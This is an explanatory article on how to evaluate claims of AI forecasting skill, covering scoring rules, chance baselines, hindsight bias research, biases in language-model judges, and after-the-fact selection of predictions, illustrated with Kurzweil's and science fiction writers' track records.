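# Guarding tests of AI foresight against credit claimed after the event

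## What a forecast is and how predictive skill is measured

Forecasting is stating how likely an outcome is before anyone can know it. Meteorologists worked out the first methods for scoring such statements around 1950. Economists and psychologists adopted them, and in the 2020s researchers began to apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on the questions in these tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who consistently rank among the best in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *FutureEval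 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but this gap is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935).

Those organisers wrote down the questions and scoring rules first, then waited for the answers. Many other claims of AI foresight begin after an event, when somebody goes back to an old text by a model and finds the event described there.

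### Forecast and postdiction

A forecast is a statement about an outcome its author cannot yet know, definite enough to be scored. An invented example is "A cyberattack will close a large European port before the end of June." A postdiction is an account fitted to an outcome already known, even if someone presents it as a prediction.

Suppose a model writes on 1 March that attackers will shut a large port, and in April they shut one for two days. The model made a forecast that came true. If it had instead written the statement in May, after the attack, the statement would be a postdiction and would get no credit, however well the model explained why the attack was bound to happen.

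Suppose the model writes the sentence on 1 March and no port closes. Instead, ransomware takes down a shipping line's booking system in April, and lorries queue outside a terminal for a day. A reader who returns to the March text may well feel that the model saw this coming, but that reader has changed "close" to "delay" and "port" to "shipping line". The reinterpreted sentence is a postdiction despite its genuine March timestamp, because the reader supplied its new meaning after the attack.

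*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a prediction, which risks being shown wrong by the data, from a postdiction, which is based on data its author already has. In the paper's example, a researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, and afterwards names the one that improved as the one that mattered. If the treatment does nothing and each measure has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the researcher has a 23% chance of finding at least one improvement (1 − 0.95⁵). Nosek and colleagues consider postdiction vital for discovering possibilities nobody had thought of, but they think it is a mistake to count it as a test.

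### Prospective tests and backtests

A prospective test records the forecaster's answers before the outcomes occur. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) calls this the gold standard but notes that it can take months or years.

Researchers who don't want to wait for outcomes run backtests, which ask a system to forecast events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. A typical question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration will officially suspend or end the 50% tariffs on imports from India before 1 March 2026. The model under test gets news only up to 15 January, and a separate program determines the answer from later articles. A backtest can score a thousand such questions at once, but it is vulnerable to leakage, which occurs when information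 about the outcome reaches the system under test, for instance through a search result or through training text from after the model's stated knowledge cutoff.

The same system can be tested both in a backtest and live. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters in a backtest on hundreds of questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The system's live test covered 64 markets. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that Alur and colleagues considered this too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market prices.

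### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no prediction leaves out most of what a forecaster knows. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that assign the same event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. Both predict yes, but with very different confidence. Scoring rules evaluate the probability itself.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not: (p − y)². Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero at best and otherwise negative, so higher is better (some authors flip the sign). Here are two invented forecasters on three invented questions, with natural logarithms:

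| Question | Outcome | Cautious: probability | Brier | Log | Bold: probability | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port closed by cyberattack? | No | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| Central bank cuts rates? | Yes | 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.36 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| Drug approved? | Yes | 0.60 | 0.16 | −0.51 | 0.10 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | −0.36 | | 0.272 | −0.80 |

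The bold forecaster is nearly perfect on two of the three questions, but one confident miss makes their average scores worse than those of someone who answers 0.5 to everything. That person would average a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of −0.69.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, the log score ranks forecasters by the joint probability they gave to everything that happened. That probability is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34, for the cautious forecaster and 0.09 for the bold one. The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme probabilities. A Brier score cannot exceed 1 on a single question, whereas the log score has no lower limit. A forecast of 0.001 for something that then happens scores −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity.

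Both rules are strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Somebody who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier in 1950, who wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. They also note that the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one. The choice of rule can change which forecaster ranks first. When Turtel and colleagues trained one copy of a model on each rule, each copy scored better on the rule it was trained on. The Brier scores were 0.1648 for the Brier-trained copy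 and 0.1653 for the log-trained copy.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of about 30% happen, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a useful check but a poor goal, as Paleka and colleagues show with the example of a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. That observer is obviously more useful but worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score correctly ranks the informed observer ahead, with an average of about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform guesser.

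### The chance baseline, and why one hit says little

Both of those conclave scores are far below 0.25 because "no" is the right answer for almost any cardinal. A score is meaningful only when compared with the chance baseline, which is the score a forecaster without skill would get under the same rules. A forecaster who knows only that a fraction b of such events happen, and forecasts b every time, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time.

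The choice of baseline makes a large difference in practice. In Turtel and colleagues' data, 27% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes". Always forecasting 0.27 would have scored about 0.204 on the test, and their best model scored 0.165. The model's lead is 0.039 over that baseline, compared with 0.085 over the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5. More than half of the apparent lead therefore came from most questions resolving "no".

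A single correct forecast should be compared with a baseline, just as an average score is. Twenty independent statements with a 10% chance each will produce at least one hit 88% of the time, and that hit will look as striking as one that came from insight. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts printed in the Wall Street Journal, that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. People who habitually make unusual forecasts are the ones who will be right when something unusual happens, and they are wrong the rest of the time. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the case of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to foresee a burst of high inflation. Sohn credited the forecast to a talk with a maker of $250 jeans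 who could not keep up with demand. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 forecasters.

### How a language model makes a forecast

Researchers get a forecast from a language model by writing a prompt. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses one that contains a question, background, the rule for settling the question and summaries of retrieved news articles. The model has to give its reasoning, an answer and a probability. The prompt also includes an explanation of the Brier score and an instruction, in capitals, to maximise it.

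Stronger systems place this step inside what Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process. In the system Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several copies of a model search the news independently, choosing each query based on the previous results, and each gives its own probability. The system uses several copies because a single run is unstable and may miss the one article that matters or settle on the wrong base rate. A supervising copy looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them, and gives one figure. A statistical correction then moves that figure away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge, giving 0.6 where 0.85 would be right. Search also helps, though less than one might guess, improving the Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.123 to 0.114.

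What comes out at the end is a number attached to a question with a deadline, and anyone can score it.

Most of what language models write doesn't take this form. A scenario of the next five years has no probabilities, and neither does a list of promising research ideas or a chatbot's answer to "what happens next in Europe?" Suppose that answer includes the line "Ports and logistics firms will come under growing pressure from attackers." The line could be one claim or two, and it has no deadline and no baseline for "growing." Such text may contain insight, but someone has to turn it into forecasts before anyone can score it.

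### Five decisions

Every evaluation of foresight, of a person or a machine, involves five decisions:

1. Which statements count as forecasts. Picking them out of a longer text is claim extraction.
2. What each statement means, including its deadline and its threshold.
3. Which outcomes it is compared with. A matching rule decides whether an event, or a later paper, fulfils the claim.
4. Who judges, and whether that judge is outcome-blind, that is, does not know what happened.
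5. Which results get reported. The full denominator is every forecast that could have counted, misses included.

In a prospective test with written resolution criteria (rules for which outcome and which source settle a question), the organisers can make all five choices before the event. All five are still open when someone rereads the line about ports and logistics firms.

Each of these decisions, if someone makes it after learning the outcome, can raise the score without any gain in skill. The table of three questions shows how this can happen even when no probability changes. Suppose the evaluator decides in July, perhaps for an excellent reason, that the drug question was badly worded and drops it. The bold forecaster's average Brier score falls from 0.272 to 0.0025, and the cautious one, at 0.065, is now far behind. Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps the question but decides that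 "approved" must have meant approval without restrictions, which the drug did not get. The bold forecaster then averages 0.005 and the cautious one 0.163.

Even a proper scoring rule can favor the worse forecaster when cases are selected by their outcomes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and some noise, with the noise making up two thirds of the variance. One forecaster knew the signal and reported it. Another, the "extremist", also knew the signal but always added 2.5, a deliberately absurd bias. Over all cases, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Judging forecasters on those cases is roughly what the public does when it asks who saw the crash coming. The ranking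 also flipped under the log score.

This result has two limits. When the signal is strong and there is little noise, the honest forecaster stays ahead even among the extreme cases, so the danger is greatest where prediction is hard. The problem comes from selecting cases by their outcome, and selecting them by the forecast, such as by keeping every case in which somebody claimed to be 90% sure, does not cause it.

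*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that scientists can fit a hypothesis to known results unintentionally, through confirmation bias or hindsight bias (the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known). It adds that the resulting overconfidence is the same whether or not they did so deliberately. Nosek and colleagues describe researchers who, after seeing a study's results, misremember its purpose and sincerely believe they predicted those results.

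## How knowing the outcome changes the way earlier statements are read

Hindsight bias is among the most studied errors of judgment. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that feature it and divided it into three components: memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. Suppose a reader thought in March that a cyberattack had a 20% chance of shutting a large port, and in April attackers shut one. Recalling the estimate as 40% would be memory distortion. Believing that the attack had to happen, given the state of the port's software, would be inevitability. Believing that they personally saw it coming would be foreseeability. A reader can show one component without another, for example by remembering the 20% correctly but still thinking that the attack was bound to happen.

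Memory distortion is probably the least serious form of hindsight bias with AI systems, because a chatbot's answer usually survives word for word. It still matters when a user insists that the chatbot "told me this would happen" and has no transcript. But even with a transcript, readers can overestimate how inevitable or foreseeable an event was. A reader can quote the March text exactly and still overrate how clearly it pointed to the April attack.

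### The same account with and without its ending

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an episode they were unlikely to know. One described Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but knew the mountains, and British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

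Each student then divided 100% among four possible outcomes. One group worked from the passage alone. Each of the other four groups read one more sentence, which gave one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Only one outcome was true, so three groups got a false ending. These are the averages for the Gurkha war, from groups of 20:

| Outcome | Probability from students given no ending | Probability from students given this ending |
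|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four episodes and several groups of students. The probability students gave to the reported outcome rose in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and it rose even when the reported outcome was false. Students who had read of a Gurkha victory that never took place found good grounds for it in the passage, so a reader's sense that a text pointed to an event is weak evidence that it did.

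The ending also changed which sentences seemed to matter. Students rated the importance of the line about the officers' caution on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.28 among those who read no ending, 5.78 among those who read of a British victory, and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, anyone who rereads a long AI scenario after the port attack will presumably notice the line about ports and pay less attention to the lines about hospitals and elections, which would have stood out after other events.

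People ought to learn from outcomes. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) illustrates this with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Four draws, with the ball put back each time, give two red and two blue, and the fifth gives blue. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball would be blue was 50% before the fifth draw and is 4/7, or 57%, after it. A reader who learns of the port attack may likewise be right to think ports more vulnerable than before. But it is a mistake to suppose that the March text already contained this lesson, or that its readers already knew it.

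Fischhoff tested for that mistake directly. In a second experiment, 80 students read the passages with their endings and had to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still put the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had read no ending. This gap was slightly smaller than the earlier 10.8 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, other students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. This task is close to what an evaluator does when deciding how much readers learned from an old text at the time.

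The bias can produce blame as easily as credit. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes the case of the scientists and the former official who assessed the earthquake risk in the Italian city of L'Aquila six days before a quake killed about 300 people there. In 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, a verdict the paper attributes to hindsight. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

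### Remembering one's own forecasts

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to compare what people had predicted with what they later thought they had predicted. Before the trips, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and about six months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their original estimates and reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

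About three quarters of the students tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to recall giving lower ones, which could be due to chance. Delay seems to have made the upward bias more common, with 67% of students showing it after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the students' median answers. According to that line, a student who had originally said an event was 30% likely would typically recall having said about 65% if the event had happened, and about 26% if it had not. These figures are rough, because some of those medians come from five judgments or fewer.

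As a result, the students remembered few surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. By the probabilities they remembered giving, however, almost no event they had considered unlikely had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth suspect that this keeps people from improving, since a forecaster who remembers no surprises has no reason to change methods. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research centre, describes the experiment to analysts and adds that analysts rarely appear, "or allow themselves to appear", very surprised by events they are following.

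The researchers also asked students who had made no forecasts beforehand what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned much the same way, so writing down a forecast did not protect students' memory of it. The researchers could check the actual forecasts because they had kept the original questionnaires.

### How large the effect is

Two reviews pooled the early research. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds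 to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. If judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as how far apart two cities are, than for other material. Claims of AI foresight concern real events, so the effect on them may be a little smaller than the pooled figures.

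Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reproduced his finding with 890 participants. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists their effect as 0.60 standard deviations, larger than the meta-analytic average. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The register also lists a second failed replication, from 2024. Both failed studies added questions about depressive symptoms and describe their results in similar terms, so they may not be independent. The bias is probably real on average, modest in size, and absent from some samples for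 reasons nobody has identified.

Even a modest bias can decide cases near a threshold. An evaluator might count a text as having predicted an event if it made the event look at least 50% likely. If knowing the outcome raises the evaluator's estimate by 10.8 points, the average Fischhoff found, then every text that an uninformed reader would have put between about 39% and 50% will pass.

Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is greater when people can tell a better story about the outcome, and that a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Language models give fluent reasons for almost everything they write. After the event, those reasons can supply a ready-made story, although no experiment cited here has tested this.

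### How experts defended forecasts that failed

The bias described so far concerns events that happened. People treat failed forecasts differently, and the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to his own summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics in tournaments from 1984 to 2003. He published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

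Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and asked what they now thought. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences:

- The conditions for a fair test of the forecast had not been met.
- An improbable shock from outside had intervened.
- The event had almost happened.
- The forecast was right and only the timing was off.
- Politics is hopelessly unpredictable anyway.
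- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was just bad luck.

An expert's excuse for a failed forecast can be true. A coup can fail by an hour, and a forecaster who gave it 70% may have understood the country better than one who gave it 10%. But experts used such excuses selectively, which suggests bias. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many said their own forecast had been a near miss, but almost none excused a rival on the same grounds. Experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate.

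Tetlock could compare how experts responded to hits and misses because he had asked them beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their view of the situation was right, and how likely if it was wrong. He could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far the result should shift an expert's confidence in that view. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and doubt them all. Hedgehogs made 80% of the calculated shift after a hit but only 19% after a miss, when some even became more confident. Foxes made 60% of it after a hit and 59% after a miss.

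Suppose an expert has one hit and one miss and, by the theorem, their confidence should rise 20 points after the hit and fall 20 after the miss, returning to where it started. A hedgehog's confidence rises 16 points and falls only 3.8, so it ends up about 12 points higher even though the hedgehog was right only half the time. A fox's confidence ends up almost unchanged.

Tetlock also tried accepting the excuses by giving partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but LeCompte notes that only implausibly large adjustments closed the accuracy gap with the foxes. It is fair to treat the same excuses this way when someone makes them for an AI system. If "it was only early" earns partial credit, it should do so for every system in the comparison, and lucky hits should lose some credit.

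### What reduces the bias

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that telling people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect", though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent the bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but a later analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

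The method with the best record of reducing hindsight bias is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis, and then judged how likely it had looked from the symptoms alone. Some first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right. They showed less bias than the other physicians, though it did not disappear.

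The number of alternatives people look for matters. In several studies, participants who had to produce two explanations for an outcome that did not happen showed less hindsight bias. Those who had to produce ten found it hard, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was never plausible. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three. Imagining alternative histories in detail also led Tetlock's experts to give probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

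Guilbault and colleagues found less encouraging results for such methods as a whole. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. This doesn't quite contradict Roese and Vohs, because one method could work even if the methods tried show no benefit on average. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on considering the opposite alone.

Written records are a simpler remedy for memory distortion, provided somebody consults them. An expert who recalls saying 65% can check the sheet where they wrote 30%. But the record has to be definite. A stored line about "growing pressure" on ports shows that the model wrote those words, but a reader who knows about the later attack can still decide how strong a warning they were. Having someone who doesn't know the outcome read such statements is a more promising way to deal with that problem.

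### Language models as judges

Evaluators can also ask a language model to decide whether an old text predicted what a recent news report describes. Hindsight bias and outcome bias could both affect its verdict. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias in 1988 as people's tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. A forecaster who guessed and was lucky then looks wiser than one who gave 90% on excellent evidence and was unlucky.

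There is little direct evidence on either bias in model judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures twelve weaknesses in these judges, including preferences for longer answers, confident answers and answers that cite an authority, and finds that even strong judges are prone to several of them. Knowledge of the outcome is not among the twelve, nor among the biases that *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) names in its survey of earlier work. Nobody seems to have repeated Fischhoff's experiments with a model judge on forecasts, at least not prominently enough to appear in these lists.

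Related results suggest that this risk is real. The closest is "fallacy oversight", listed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), where a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. In the paper's example, a flawed argument reaches the true conclusion that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. A judge that accepts this argument would presumably also overrate a badly argued forecast that came true. The analogy is limited because a forecast, unlike a comparison of two numbers, has no right answer that anyone could have worked out at the time.

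Information that an LLM judge should disregard can also sway it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests how seeing the score from an earlier evaluation affects a judge. Researchers tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, where neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the score's influence. Warnings fail in a similar way with people, but a single combination is weak evidence for a general rule.

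Model judges may not reveal such influences either. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers, asked models to compare them, then swapped the labels and asked again. On a set of creative writing, swapping the labels "new (2025)" and "old (1950)" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. The judges' explanations did not mention the labels in any condition. Fischhoff's students were similarly unable to tell how much the ending had affected them. Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better or worse.

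A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give the same AI-written scenario to many fresh copies of a judge and ask each how strongly the text points to an event such as a port closure. Some copies would see no news, some would see a true report of a closure, and others would see an invented report of a different event and be asked about that event instead. If the invented report also raised the rating for its event, the judge would be reading the reported outcome back into the text, as the students did with the Gurkha victory.

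Using a fresh copy of the judge model that has not been shown the outcome is also a possible remedy. People cannot do the same, because they cannot consult a version of themselves that has not heard the news. Christian and Mazor (2026) report in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that self-blinding reduces biases in models. But if the judge's training text already covers the port attack, leaving the news report out of the prompt does not blind the judge to the outcome.

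## Choosing after the event which statements were predictions

When an AI's output is a long report or a chat transcript, someone has to extract the claims before a judge can rate them. An extractor who knows what happened can fill the list with hits, without inventing anything, by selecting the statements that came true. Even a blind judge can rate only the statements on that list.

### From a sentence to a claim

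Suppose that in January a model writes an outlook for the year that includes this sentence: "If sanctions tighten, ports and logistics firms may come under growing pressure from attackers, and insurers could start to withdraw cover." In April, ransomware takes down a shipping line's booking system. Sanctions have not changed, and insurers have not started to withdraw cover. The table shows how an extractor who has read the April news handles the sentence.

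| Step | The claim after this step | How knowing about April helps |
|---|---|---|
| Split the sentence and choose a part | If sanctions tighten, logistics firms may come under growing pressure from attackers | The extractor can treat the ports and the insurers as background |
| Drop the condition | Logistics firms may come under growing pressure from attackers | Sanctions did not tighten, so the original forecast never applied |
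| Drop the hedge | Logistics firms will come under growing pressure from attackers | A "may" earns little credit, and the extractor knows that "will" is safe |
| Reword | A cyberattack will disrupt a logistics firm | "Pressure" turns into the kind of pressure that occurred |
| Add a date | A cyberattack will disrupt a logistics firm this spring | The model gave no deadline, so the extractor takes one from the news |

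Each of these edits is defensible. People often write "may" when they mean "probably will", and a claim without a deadline needs one before anyone can score it. But the extractor makes the edits only when they help the model's score. If April had been quiet, the same person could have kept the "if" and the "may" and concluded that the model had made no prediction.

Choosing which claims to list has a larger effect than editing them. Suppose a report makes 40 checkable claims and 12 of them (30%) come true. An extractor who knows the outcomes lists eight of the claims as "key predictions", and seven of those (88%) are true. The list gives each claim with its original date and wording, but it omits 27 of the 28 false ones. Eight claims drawn at random would include 2.4 true ones on average, and would include seven or more about once in 3,400 tries.

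The way an extractor splits a text into claims can also raise the rate, even if every claim is graded. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's assessment of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, discussed below, pointed out that three statements may depend on a fourth. If the fourth is right, a generous grader counts four hits, but if it is wrong, the grader counts the whole block as one miss. If five of ten such blocks come true, the grader counts 20 hits and five misses, so a forecaster who was right half the time scores 80%.

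### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes many statements about life in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) extracted 147 predictions from the book and graded them himself: 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counts the first two groups together, which gives 86%. In another assessment of the book, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces, he counted 108 predictions and put 102 of them (94%) in those two groups.

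Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He argues that he made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. Tetlock's experts used the same defence, that "only the timing was off". It may well be fair, but it needs a limit on how late a prediction can come true and still count, and Kurzweil set his limit after 2009.

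Other grades depend on how Kurzweil read his own words ten years later. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, and gave a travel jacket with 18 pockets as an illustration. He had also predicted that people would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted nearly a dozen by including the printer on the desk, and added that multi-core processors would soon raise the number.

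He also has a reasonable complaint about one critic, who listed three of his accurate predictions and five "false" ones and ignored nearly all the others. Someone who wants a forecaster to look bad can choose claims after the event as easily as an admirer can.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, tried to keep both Kurzweil and his critics from choosing which statements counted as predictions. He broke Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to grade them. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so even those who stopped early did not choose which statements they graded.

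Armstrong's instructions dealt with ambiguity at length and allowed two extra years, to 2011. A prediction had to be something a reader in 1999 could have used to their advantage, so a brilliant statement that nobody would have understood at the time did not count. Assessors did not give unclear statements the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example is "Two mighty towers will fall", which now seems to refer to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but could equally have meant the decline of two institutions.

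The volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering site, who had nearly the same instructions, the corresponding figures were 30% and 57%. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to grade, but together they graded all but one, so the difference between the groups comes mostly from how they judged.

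The same seems to be true of the much larger gap between the volunteers and Kurzweil. Even if Armstrong's list had been Kurzweil's 147 predictions plus 25 complete failures, the 127 he counted as successes would still have made up 74% of it. Differences in which predictions were extracted can therefore explain some of the fall from 86% to 42%, but the rest has to come from how the graders interpreted the words and what they believed about the world. Several readers suspected that the volunteers didn't know how widely some new technologies had spread, so the volunteers may sometimes have been wrong.

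Neither rate has a proper baseline. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked how to calculate chance for such varied statements, nobody had a good method. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but marked as true the accompanying prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A forecaster who adds a safe prediction to every bold one will be right at least half the time. Another reader was in high school when the book came out and remembered marking which predictions seemed believable then. If that copy still exists, it would be a rare record of how obvious each prediction looked beforehand.

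### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky reports a larger exercise from 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned the research firm Arb to grade predictions from their non-fiction. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' published non-fiction. Its researchers extracted the predictions by text search and by reading, and contractors helped score them.

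Most of the predictions had no date. Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This is crude, but it treats hits and misses alike, unlike a date taken from news of the event. Arb put unclear cases in a separate class, which Karnofsky leaves out when he calculates that Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. Asimov's figure would be 35% if the unclear cases counted as wrong and 56% if they counted as right.

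The next table includes the unclear cases in the total to make the gradings easier to compare. Arb's rows cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

| Forecaster | Who extracted the claims | Who graded them | Right | Unclear or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (147) | Kurzweil | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Kurzweil (172) | Armstrong | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
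| Kurzweil (171) | Armstrong | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Asimov (66) | Arb | Arb and contractors | 35% | 21% | 44% |
| Clarke (325) | Arb | Arb and contractors | 40% | 15% | 46% |
| Heinlein (67) | Arb | Arb and contractors | 28% | 10% | 61% |

Another futurist, like Kurzweil, graded their own forecasts generously. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reviews that futurist's 1990s forecasts about 2025 and rates 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct". The outside gradings in the table are far lower, but the predictions differ too much in difficulty and time horizon to rank the forecasters by these scores.

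Arb's scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for "prescient, no trend to go off". The ratings are a sensible attempt at a baseline, and they show how poorly Heinlein did, with only one of 17 difficult predictions right. But they also give anyone writing a headline more accuracy figures to choose from. Asimov's accuracy is 44% overall, 73% for technology predictions, and 83% for difficult technology predictions with a definite date, of which there were only six. Karnofsky reports all of these figures.

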